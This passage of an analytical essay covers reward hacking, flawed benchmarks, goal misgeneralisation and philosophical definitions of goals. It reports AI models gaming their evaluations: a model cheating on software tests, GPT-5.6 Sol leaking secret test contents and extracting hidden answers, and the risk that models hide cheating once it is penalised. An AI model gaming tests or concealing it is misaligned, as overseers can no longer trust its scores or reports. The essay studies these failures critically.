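The last objection is that nobody knows how to write human values as a cost function, and that a system optimising an imperfect measure will exploit its flaws. Perrier replies that every method that optimises something has this problem, and that minimax and game-theoretic designs can account for attempts to game the objective. The first point is fair, but it does not make the objective any easier to write. A minimax controller is designed for the worst plant or opponent in a stated set, but it minimises the same written cost against all of them. If a toxicity score does not count some kinds of insult, a controller that keeps the score low under every disturbance will still let those insults through.

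## What can be wrong with an objective that a system provably meets?

As the toxicity score shows, a proof can be sound while the objective is wrong. The instrument may measure something other than what people care about. The written requirement may reject good results or accept bad ones. Or a system trained on a correct objective may learn to pursue a different one, without anyone noticing until conditions change.

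*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. It distinguishes whoever sets a goal from the system that pursues it. In one example, an office manager wants the building to stay within 2 degrees of 20 °C. The thermostat and heater pursue this goal but did not set it. On this account, people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The manager can therefore lose control of the temperature even when the heating works exactly as its makers designed it to and no machine has taken control.

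### A candle beside the thermometer

Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors, the thermostat is set to 20 °C, and someone puts a candle next to the thermometer. The candle makes the thermometer read 8 degrees too high but adds negligible heat to the rest of the room. A controller with integral action, which removes any lasting error, cuts the heat until the reading is back at 20 °C, leaving the room at 12 °C.

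If the thermometer reads c degrees too high, the proportional heater settles at

T = (K(r − c) + h·T_out) / (K + h).

The table compares how much the room cools because of the candle with how much it cools if the outdoor temperature drops by 10 degrees instead.

| Controller | Room without candle | Room with candle | Drop due to candle | Drop due to weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater fixed at 20 units | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
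| Proportional, K = 4 | 16 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Proportional, K = 9 | 18 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 1 |
| With integral action | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The room's temperature shifts by a fraction K/(K + h) of the thermometer's error and a fraction h/(K + h) of any change in the weather. These fractions add up to 1, so raising the gain K to reduce the effect of the weather increases the effect of the thermometer's error. If the controller regulates the reading perfectly, the room's temperature is off by the full error.

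Fixing the problem requires other information. An engineer who knows h can tell that something is wrong, because a room at 20 °C would be losing 20 units of heat and the heater is supplying only 12. A second thermometer would also help if it were away from the candle.

### Reward hacking

A system with more options than a thermostat might light the candle itself. Take the quadratic cost from earlier, with heat priced at ρ = 1/4, but apply it to the reading:

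(reading − 20)² + u²/4.

Without a candle, the lowest-cost steady state is a room at 16 °C, with a cost of 80. Now suppose the controller can warm the thermometer by c degrees at no cost. The lowest-cost room temperature becomes 0.8(20 − c), and the cost falls to (20 − c)²/5.

| Warmth from the candle | Room | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

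A heating system scored on its thermometer reading can get the best possible score by warming the thermometer and leaving the room unheated. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means improving a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

A language model can score better on its training objective while its answers get worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The score is only a proxy for the quality of the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. With enough training, the score kept rising while quality fell. Rafailov and colleagues later found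 similar declines with methods that train no separate reward model.

The survey calls this outcome "a structural guarantee", which is too strong. If the controller cannot warm the thermometer separately from the room, minimising the cost function more thoroughly does not make the room worse. A flawed measure causes damage when the system can reach states where the measure does not match the purpose, and a more capable system can usually reach more of these states.

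Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, quote a 2026 abstract from the AI company Anthropic about one possible trigger. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of activity inside a language model that corresponds to desperation. They report that it helped cause some cases of reward hacking, in which the model devised a way to cheat on software tests after repeatedly failing them.

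### Tests as specifications

Software tests are specifications that a computer can check. A program that provably passes them may still not do what the user wants. The tests may also reject a program that does what the user wants.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about a year and a half to measure progress. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests, and its fix counts only if every test passes. OpenAI, which released the set in 2024, had three experts check each candidate problem for faulty tests.

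Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems, which is 82 of the 138:

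- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the report did not mention. One report asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any repair that gave the function another name failed.
- In 26, the tests covered extra work. One report described a missing root in a number-theory function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three separate issues.
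- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 per cent is a share of these hard problems only. The same 82 problems make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the report alone, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 per cent.

A model could score above that limit by having seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. A higher score on such problems is a sign of memory rather than skill. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that the parameter was probably added in a particular version of the software, which the model had apparently learned from the project's release notes.

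The audit was also better suited to finding tests that reject good repairs than tests that accept bad ones, because OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed. Tests that accept bad repairs let models pass, so most of them would be among the 362 problems that nobody audited.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

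Sometimes the tests omit a rule about how the system may pass them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The scoring program alone would have accepted such results, so METR had to decide how to count them.

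| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. Counting cheating as success measures the wrong thing, because an employer's problem has no hidden answer to extract. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, which could perhaps have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

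### Learning the wrong objective

Suppose the thermometer is accurate and the requirement is right. Engineers train a controller on days when it is 0 °C outdoors, always starting with the room at 20 °C, and reward it for each minute the room stays at that temperature. The rewards from these days cannot distinguish a controller that holds the room at 20 °C from one that holds the heater at 20 units. Both earn the full reward, because the room loses exactly 20 units of heat in this weather.

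When the outdoor temperature drops to −10 °C, the first controller still keeps the room at 20 °C, while the second lets it cool to 10 °C. The second controller still works, since it compensates for a sag in mains voltage until the heater again delivers 20 units, but it has the wrong goal of keeping the heater's output constant instead of the room's temperature. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for an objective that matched the intended one only in training.

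*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raised the general question of how a learned model's objective might differ from the loss function its developers trained it on. The paper covers models that are themselves optimisers, but the problem can also arise in a system that does no searching or planning, such as the heater.

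Langosco and colleagues published the best-known early experiments in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When tested with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

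More varied training helps, because a few days at −10 °C would expose a controller that keeps the heater's output constant. But if no one lights a candle near the thermometer during training, "keep the room at 20 °C" and "keep the reading at 20 °C" earn the same reward whatever the weather.

Outsiders rarely know what training rewarded in current language models, so they can't easily tell this fault from the others. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating has at least two possible explanations. Its training tests may have had flaws that let it cheat, so training rewarded cheating and the model learned to do it. Or training may have rewarded only honest solutions, but the model learned to pass tests by any available route, which looks the same as solving them honestly when no shortcut exists. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

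Training a model to stop cheating creates the same ambiguity. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, a model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by learning to hide its cheating. METR therefore finds the overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI caught and reported it, and would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it.

### Targets in place of maxima

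Some researchers think designers should give AI systems targets to hold instead of quantities to maximise. Living things mostly work this way, which physiologists call homeostasis. An animal needs water, but too much is dangerous, and once it has enough it turns to something else. A system that maximises a quantity can always gain from more of it, but one with a target range gains nothing more once it is inside the range. Proponents argue that this limits the resources a system with a target will use and the harm it will do.

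Giving a system several targets at once is supposed to add a further safeguard. If the system minimizes the sum of squared errors, missing two targets by 3 degrees each gives 18, while hitting one and missing the other by 6 gives 36, so the system does best by spreading the error across both targets. A plain sum of the errors would be 6 in both cases.

For quantities where more is better, proponents recommend diminishing returns. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes a run in which a language model could harvest 10 units a step and had to divide them between two goods. It ended with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. An even split would have given 615 of each, for the same total of 1,230. But if the value of each good is the logarithm of its amount, the even split is worth 12.8 and the actual one 12.0.

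Neither argument helps when the thermometer is wrong. In the candle example, the controller met its target of 20 because the candle warmed the thermometer without heating the room. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) discusses this problem in reinforcement learning, under the name "wireheading of bounded homeostatic rewards".

### Language models with two targets

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models would keep to such targets when told about them. In each trial, the model received the current state as text and chose an action, up to 100 times in a row. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both mostly succeeded when there was one target and random fluctuations.

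The next task had two independent quantities, A and B, each with a target of 100. At every step the model chose how much to add to each. It could not remove anything, so when a quantity was too high the right action was to add nothing and wait. The reward, which the model also saw, was highest at the target and fell on both sides. In one trial GPT-4o mini began well and then did this:

| Step | Amount added to B | B's distance from target | A's distance from target |
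|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| 10 | 10 | +24 | −2 |
| 32 | 20 | +327 | +10 |
| 47 | 85 | +1,038 | +2 |
| 99 | 325 | +10,984 | −6 |

In another trial, it kept both quantities close to their targets for 41 steps, then drove B to 227 above target by the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku also pushed one quantity far too high in some runs. Pihlakas and colleagues report that some trials succeeded to the end, but that a model usually did not recover once it went wrong. In the task with two goods, telling the model to balance them improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

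The state was accurate and the reward favoured the right action in these runs, so neither a bad instrument nor a bad requirement explains them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have left the models with a tendency to maximise, or to add up rewards in a way that allows one to be neglected. Either would be a kind of goal misgeneralisation. They also suggest that a model may be continuing the pattern of its own recent actions. In the run above, the amounts added to B from step 31 were 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35. A program that continues number sequences would produce the same list without having a goal of maximising anything. The model also kept A near its target, which suggests that it had not abandoned the task altogether.

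The evidence is limited. Each model had ten trials, and the paper reports selected runs without overall failure rates. Most of the work was done in early 2025 with small models that are now well out of date. The experiments also don't show whether a system that really pursues a target range is safer, because in the failed runs the models stopped pursuing theirs. They do show that instructing a system to stay within a range does not guarantee that it will.

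In the design by Wang, Yang and colleagues, the fast loop keeps the agent's current goal within a "stability region". Building this would require a way to measure how far a goal has drifted, and that measurement could be fooled into showing the goal inside the region when it has drifted out.

### The price of certainty

A target temperature range may not limit the effort that a system puts into staying within it. Suppose a planning system's objective is to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C all winter, and it maximises the probability of success. One heater has a 1 per cent chance of failing. With a second, independent heater, the chance that both fail is 0.01 per cent, and with a third, the chance that all three fail is 0.0001 per cent. Each extra heater slightly raises the probability of success, so the system always has a reason to add another. It may also acquire guards, fuel reserves and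 more and more thermometers to confirm that the room is still in range.

An ordinary thermostat does none of this, because it responds to the present error and does not estimate the chance of a future one. The objection therefore applies to systems that plan, which are the ones people propose to safeguard with target ranges.

Penalising effort gives the system a reason to stop. If success is worth £10,000 and a heater costs £10, the second heater is worth buying because it adds £99 of expected value. The third would add only 99 pence, so the system stops at two. But suppose the system can spend 50 pence to launch a helper program that buys heaters with someone else's money. If the objective counts only the system's own spending, launching the helper is worthwhile, and the helper has no reason to stop. Defenders of target ranges reply that a well-designed system would count its helper's actions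 as its own and would have other targets that buying too many heaters would violate. That would work if the designer could measure everything that results from the system's actions, which is much harder than measuring a room's temperature.

The designer could instead require a fixed level of reliability. Chin and colleagues leave this level to whoever sets the goal, and mention equipment that must work within its specified conditions 95 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent is enough for the room, one heater meets the requirement and a second adds nothing, but ten heaters and a guard also meet it. The requirement removes the incentive for excess without forbidding it, so the designer still needs a rule that favours modest plans.

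People also change their minds, and Chin and colleagues argue that to stay in control they must be able to reset their goals as well as achieve them. Suppose the householder goes on holiday and wants to turn the dial down to 15 °C. If the planner must keep the room between 19 and 21 °C all winter, turning the dial down is a disturbance, and locking the dial makes success more likely. Proponents of target ranges expect such systems to accept interruption readily, since a system that has reached its target gains nothing by carrying on, but this is plausible for a task that ends, such as warming the room once. The designer could change the objective to "keep the room at whatever temperature the dial shows", as a thermostat does, but the planner could then let the room go cold and turn the dial down to match.

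## Do the definitions give goals to things that have none?

Somebody gave the thermostat and the planner objectives, even if bad ones, but a marble in a bowl has both plasticity and persistence without having been given any. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone flicks it up. A damped pendulum, which loses energy to friction, comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts, and returns there after a gust of wind displaces it. Hardly anyone would say that the marble or the pendulum has a goal.

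Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls systems like the marble equilibrium systems, because they tend toward a steady state and return to it after a disturbance. Some equilibrium systems do seem to have goals, such as the one that controls the water in a mammal's blood, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it into the blood. A good definition would include this system and exclude the marble. Nagel knew that plasticity and persistence alone could not distinguish them, and conceded that both occur in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

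### A spring and a controller with the same equation

Two carts of mass m stand on level, frictionless rails, and x is a cart's distance to the right of a mark. A spring and a damper connect the first cart to a wall. The spring pulls it toward the mark with a force of −kx, and the damper resists its motion with a force of −cx'. The second cart has a motor, a sensor and a controller. The controller reads the cart's position and speed, computes −kx − cx', and makes the motor supply that force. Both carts therefore obey

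mx'' = −kx − cx'.

Let m = 1 kilogram, k = 4 newtons per metre and c = 4 newton-seconds per metre. If either cart starts from rest at x = 1, its position after t seconds is (1 + 2t)e^(−2t). It is 41 centimetres from the mark after one second, 9 after two and less than 2 after three. Because the two carts move identically, a definition based only on how the closed loop moves when undisturbed must give a goal to both carts or to neither.

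Pushing the carts does not reveal the differences either, because a push adds the same term to both equations. The differences appear only when someone interferes with the mechanism.

| Change | Cart on a spring | Cart with a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Steady push of 2 newtons to the right | Settles 0.5 m right of the mark | Same |
| Sensor reads 0.2 m too far right | Has no sensor | Settles 0.2 m left of the mark |
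| Electricity fails | Still returns to the mark | Does not return after a push |
| Someone wants it to stop at 0.3 m | They must move the wall 0.3 m | They must change one number |

The heated room also has an unheated double. With K = 4 and an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, the heated room's temperature changes at the rate T' = −5(T − 16). An unheated room with walls five times as leaky obeys the same equation when it is 16 °C outdoors. A visitor who gives off 5 units of heat warms either room by one degree. The rooms do respond differently to the weather, since a 10-degree drop outdoors cools the heated room by 2 degrees and the unheated one by 10. But an observer has to know which disturbance to try, and no push distinguishes the carts.

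### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, tried to exclude marbles and pendulums by requiring the variables to be independent. At any given moment, the value of one variable must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. When a pendulum is at 30 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its path with a force of half its weight. The laws of nature allow no other value, so the angle and the restoring force are not independent.

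The condition leaves open which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several readings and tests each one on a new example.

The most straightforward reading of the condition requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. An ideal pendulum fails this test, as it should. But a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band passes if the band's length varies with temperature, because temperature and gravity are independent. A pendulum that hangs from a balloon also passes, because changes in air pressure move the balloon up and down and slightly alter the pull of gravity. Neither pendulum has a goal, so the condition is too weak. Most real pendulums also meet it, because they are subject to air resistance and other varying influences.

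Gravity alone brings the bob back in both of these pendulums. Bedau therefore considers requiring two independent restoring forces. The blood system meets this requirement, because the kidneys and the muscles each help to restore the balance, while the rubber-band and balloon pendulums do not. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it also meets it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal, so this version of the definition still gives goals to things that have none.

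Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well as independent would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together. But it would also exclude the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other. The requirement therefore excludes too much, and Bedau holds that some complicated equilibrium systems would still satisfy it.

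Another possibility is to require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. All the pendulums fail this test, but so does almost everything that has a goal, because a goal-directed system works by matching its response to the disturbance. When the room with K = 4 settles, the heater supplies 16 units of heat because the walls lose 16.

Nagel's later version, from 1977, makes an exception for this. It requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The heated room also passes, because cutting the wire from the thermometer lets any temperature occur with any heater power.

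Bedau replies that a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on how the parts fit together. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing counteracts a push on the marble. By Nagel's test, the intact bowl and marble had counteracted the push themselves, so the condition again counts a system with no goal as goal-directed.

A defender of Nagel could object that the broken bowl leaves no restoring force, whereas the unhitched governor still has arms that can take any position. This objection doesn't apply to the cart on the spring. Once unhooked, the spring can have any length wherever the cart stands, just as the governor's arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the spring passes the test if the governor does.

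The last repair Bedau considers, drawn from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. This requirement seems to exclude the marble and include a guided missile. In reply, Bedau combines the balloon, the rubber band and the steel bob, puts an electromagnet beneath, and hangs the whole thing from the bob of another pendulum. He encloses it in a chamber without gravity, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature inside depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is now extremely indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

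This contraption is also a problem for definitions that rely on energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues required a purposeful object to supply the energy for its own behaviour, and Heylighen and Joslyn required a goal-directed system to work to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. These requirements exclude the marble and the cart on the spring. But in a chamber without gravity, the bob has no resting place unless the electromagnet draws power to create one. If the generator counts as part of the system, the contraption meets both requirements.

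### A target inside the mechanism

Okasha concludes that attempts of this kind have arguably failed, and that a definition should depend on what is inside a system. He thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end point and helps produce the process. In the simplest case, the system compares this inner state with its actual state and then changes the actual state. The controlled cart fits this description if its memory holds a target position and its processor subtracts the measured position from it, whereas nothing in the marble or the bowl makes such a comparison.

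The spring is harder to exclude. Its unstretched length and the position of the wall determine where the cart stops. The spring's stretch is the distance between the cart and that stopping point, and its pull is proportional to the stretch. One could call the stopping point the reference, the stretch the error and the pull the output. Anyone who denies that the spring has a goal must explain why a number in a memory chip represents a position and the length of a spring does not. Okasha admits that it is difficult to say exactly what representation means.

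The table of the two carts suggests an answer, which is to require a signal that can be wrong. A faulty sensor gives the controller a false reading of the cart's position, and the controller acts on it. This cannot happen with the spring, because its stretch is the cart's displacement. The requirement would separate the two carts, and it fits the emphasis that Powers and colleagues put on the signals from a system's own input device. But a sensor reading represents where the cart is, not where it ought to be. An electromagnet beneath a pendulum could also get false readings from a magnetometer, even if its designers had no resting place in mind for the pendulum.

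Requiring a represented goal may also exclude too much. Okasha is unsure whether the account covers processes such as the regulation of body temperature or the growth of a tadpole into a frog. It would cover the tadpole's growth only if something in the tadpole's genome represented the adult frog, which is controversial.

### Goals and benefits

Bedau thinks the search for a more complicated mechanism was a mistake. On his account, a marble in a bowl has no goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

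In his main argument, Bedau changes who or what benefits from the marble's motion but keeps the motion the same. In one example, a creature's organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature keeps upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, someone puts a marble and bowl on a table to find out how steady the table is. In both cases, the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that being part of a larger and more complex system doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system with many planets, rings and moons may contain a simple equilibrium system, although neither has a goal.

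This account needs a notion of benefit that does not apply to everything. Roughly, X is good for Y if Y has interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else values, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The vortex in a draining bath lasts only as long as water flows into it, but the water is not good for the vortex, because nothing can make a vortex better or worse off.

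Bedau offers value as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so it does not settle the case of the carts. Both carts might hold a camera steady for a photographer, and then both would meet the condition. A goal-directed system also does not always have to produce a benefit. Bedau allows that it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended that it would.

Even with this allowance, the condition seems to exclude some goals that matter in practice, such as that of the trained controller that holds the heater's output constant instead of the room's temperature. Nobody intended this, and on a cold day it benefits nobody. An engineer who wants to know why the room is cold still needs to say what the controller is holding constant, and "its goal" is a natural term for it. Bedau could answer that the controller only behaves as if it had that goal, but the engineer would then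 need another word for the same thing and a theory of how to detect it.

The account also cannot explain purpose in purely causal terms unless benefit can first be explained in those terms. Bedau thinks this is less of a loss than it appears, because people can tell by ordinary observation whether a plant is healthy. Some philosophers explain a thing's good by its natural purpose, which could make the account circular. Bedau replies that it is circular only for someone who accepts that theory of value, and that even then the two theories together could be informative.

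### Bottle caps and basins

AI researchers had the same problem when they tried to define an optimiser, which is roughly a system that drives some quantity to a high value. Under one type of definition, a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Filan points out in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that the cap on a bottle of water fits this definition, because the water would evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. The walls of the heated room would also count as optimising its temperature, since the room would be as cold as the street without them.

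Filan concedes that the cap is a weak example against a version of the definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which excludes anything that is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. Filan offers his own liver as a stronger example because a liver has no simple description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine his liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

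Filan would prefer a definition that refers to the algorithm inside the system. For example, gradient ascent is an optimisation algorithm because each step improves its objective a little, and a programmer can see this by reading the code. He wants to be able to identify an optimiser before running it, because running an unrecognised one might be dangerous. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had found such a definition.

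The definition he criticised also misses some real optimisers. In Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a fairly good Go player is trying to win a game. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he dies, disappears or starts to play very badly. Suppose the player has a 70 per cent chance of winning and Shin would have 99 per cent. Removing the player would then make his side more likely to win, so by the definition he is not optimising for a win, although he chooses every move with that aim.

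In 2020, Flint offered a different definition, which applies to a whole physical system rather than to an optimiser that acts on something else. The system is an optimising system if it tends to move from any state in a broad basin to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something perturbs it on the way. Control engineers call the basin a region of attraction.

A capped bottle of water does not qualify as an optimising system. The water ends up inside the bottle only if it starts there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If a drop is put outside, it does not go back in. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify either, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all stop. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part of the system doing the optimising. The person and the economy together form an optimising system if the person's bank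 balance tends to rise despite obstacles.

A ball in a valley does qualify. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, the target is the bottom, and the ball still gets there if someone moves it while it is rolling. Flint accepts this result and calls the ball a weak case. A barrier across the slope would stop it, and so would reshaping it into a cube. A robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the valley, ball and robot together are more robust. Flint sees a continuous range between the two cases.

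Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within his optimising systems, and the robot belongs to it but the ball does not. The ball is therefore a counterexample only if one uses his definition of an optimising system as a definition of having a goal. Something else has to distinguish goal-directed agents from other optimising systems. Flint describes one feature that might help, which is how easily a system can be given a new target. A microscopic change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball somewhere else, but no microscopic change would make the ball roll to a different place.

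This feature separates the two carts, since one needs a new number and the other a new wall. But it does not exclude every pendulum. If a pendulum has a steel bob with an electromagnet on each side, and a switch determines which magnet is on, a tiny movement of the switch changes where the pendulum comes to rest. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) also find it unclear how this feature could show which part of a system is the agent, because interfering with almost any part changes the outcome.

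### Goals in different degrees

If no condition excludes the marble, one can accept that it has a very simple goal. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* defends this view. It argues that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from primitive versions, and that simple homeostatic circuits such as thermostats are good candidates for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. It finds a minimal form of goal-directedness throughout physics.

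The evolutionary argument is not conclusive, because a precursor of a thing need not be a small amount of that thing. The limbs that evolved into wings were not slightly wings. Still, the view gives an answer to one of Nagel's objections. He thought that if nearly every process were goal-directed, the term would be superfluous because it would distinguish nothing. But temperature is a useful concept even though every object has one, because some objects are hotter than others.

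The comparison works only if we can measure how goal-directed a system is, as a thermometer measures temperature. Flint's measure is robustness, which depends on how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. A marble in a deep steel bowl withstands shoves from every side, while a single cold night may stop a migrating bird. To rank the bird above the marble, we would have to count detours around storms for more than resistance to shoves, and Flint's measure includes no rule for weighting them.

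*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* suggests drawing the distinction by whether a system can move away from a goal for a while in order to reach it later, which the paper treats as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour. It starts with a system that only moves downhill in energy and builds up to one that can go around an obstacle. If the bowl has a ridge partway down, a marble that starts from rest behind the ridge stays there. The cart with the controller would also get stuck at a wall across its rails, because it would keep pushing toward the mark. By this test, the spring and the simple controller rank with the marble, and a rat that finds its way through a maze ranks above them.

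Bedau also objects that accepting all equilibrium systems would assign the wrong goals to defective ones, and treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree does not answer this objection. The room with integral action and a thermometer that reads two degrees low settles at 22 °C and returns there whenever someone disturbs it. Most people would say that it is failing to reach 20 °C. But if its goal is whatever state it robustly returns to, it is achieving its goal at 22 °C and does not count as defective.

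### Adapting to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The rock reduces the flow of water, so, like the bottle cap, it would count as an optimiser under the definition that Filan rejected.

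The paper turns this idea into a series of experiments on a mouse. The mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

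If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. Choosing left now gives the 0.7 chance, and a mouse that has learned about the change over repeated trials will switch. The mouse will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

Further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it also stops adapting to the position of the cheese, which shows that it was responding to the consequences of its choice. An algorithm uses these results to label the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its objective.

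A marble in a bowl fails this test because it would roll down whether an experimenter connected the bottom of the bowl to a bell, a trapdoor or nothing. The test does not require a judgement about who benefits and, unlike Nagel's condition, does not depend on counting variables.

It also excludes the thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the controller keeps the same rule with K = 4. At 16 °C the cooler removes 16 units of heat and the walls lose 16 more, so the temperature falls by 32 degrees an hour. As the room gets colder, the error grows and the thermostat makes the cooler work harder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents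 often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

The result for the two carts is less satisfying. If someone reverses the motor's wires, the controller drives its cart away from the mark and does not correct the mistake, so neither it nor the spring is an agent on its own. Both qualify if we include the people who made them, since an engineer who needed to hold a heavier cart would also fit a stiffer spring. Similarly, a plumber's plug of exactly the same shape as the rock would be part of an agent if the plumber would have made a bigger one for a wider pipe. The definition therefore classifies identical objects differently according to their history, whereas Nagel and Braithwaite wanted the classification to depend on a thing's present organisation.

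The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that its algorithm identifies agents correctly. One assumption is that only decisions adapt in the way the experiments detect. Without it, the algorithm may label something as a decision when it is not one. The theorem therefore cannot show that no physical process will pass the test by accident, because it assumes this.

Whether an AI system counts as an agent depends largely on whether it is still learning. Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally does not qualify, because its developers have frozen it and it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. A language model may be an exception, even with fixed weights. If a user tells it that two commands have swapped effects, it may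 switch which one it uses, much as a person would.

The results also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the model leaves out a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the algorithm labels those variables as decisions. Suppose a householder would turn the dial the other way if they learned that the heater had become a cooler. An investigator who records the heater's power but leaves out the householder and the dial will find that the power adapts to its own consequences, and will conclude that the heater is making the decision.

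## Do the definitions miss goals that are never reached?

A cat that crouches all afternoon at an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse, although no mouse comes out. Plasticity and persistence are ways of reaching an outcome, and the cat doesn't reach one. Some definitions may therefore imply that the cat has no goal, even though they imply that a marble in a bowl has one. Tugby's *Teleology* discusses this as the problem of goal failure, a name taken from the philosopher Nissen.

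The heated room has the same problem if someone unplugs the heater when it is 0 °C outdoors. The room settles at 0 °C, and only the definition based on the reference still gives 20 °C as the goal.

### Goals that send no signal

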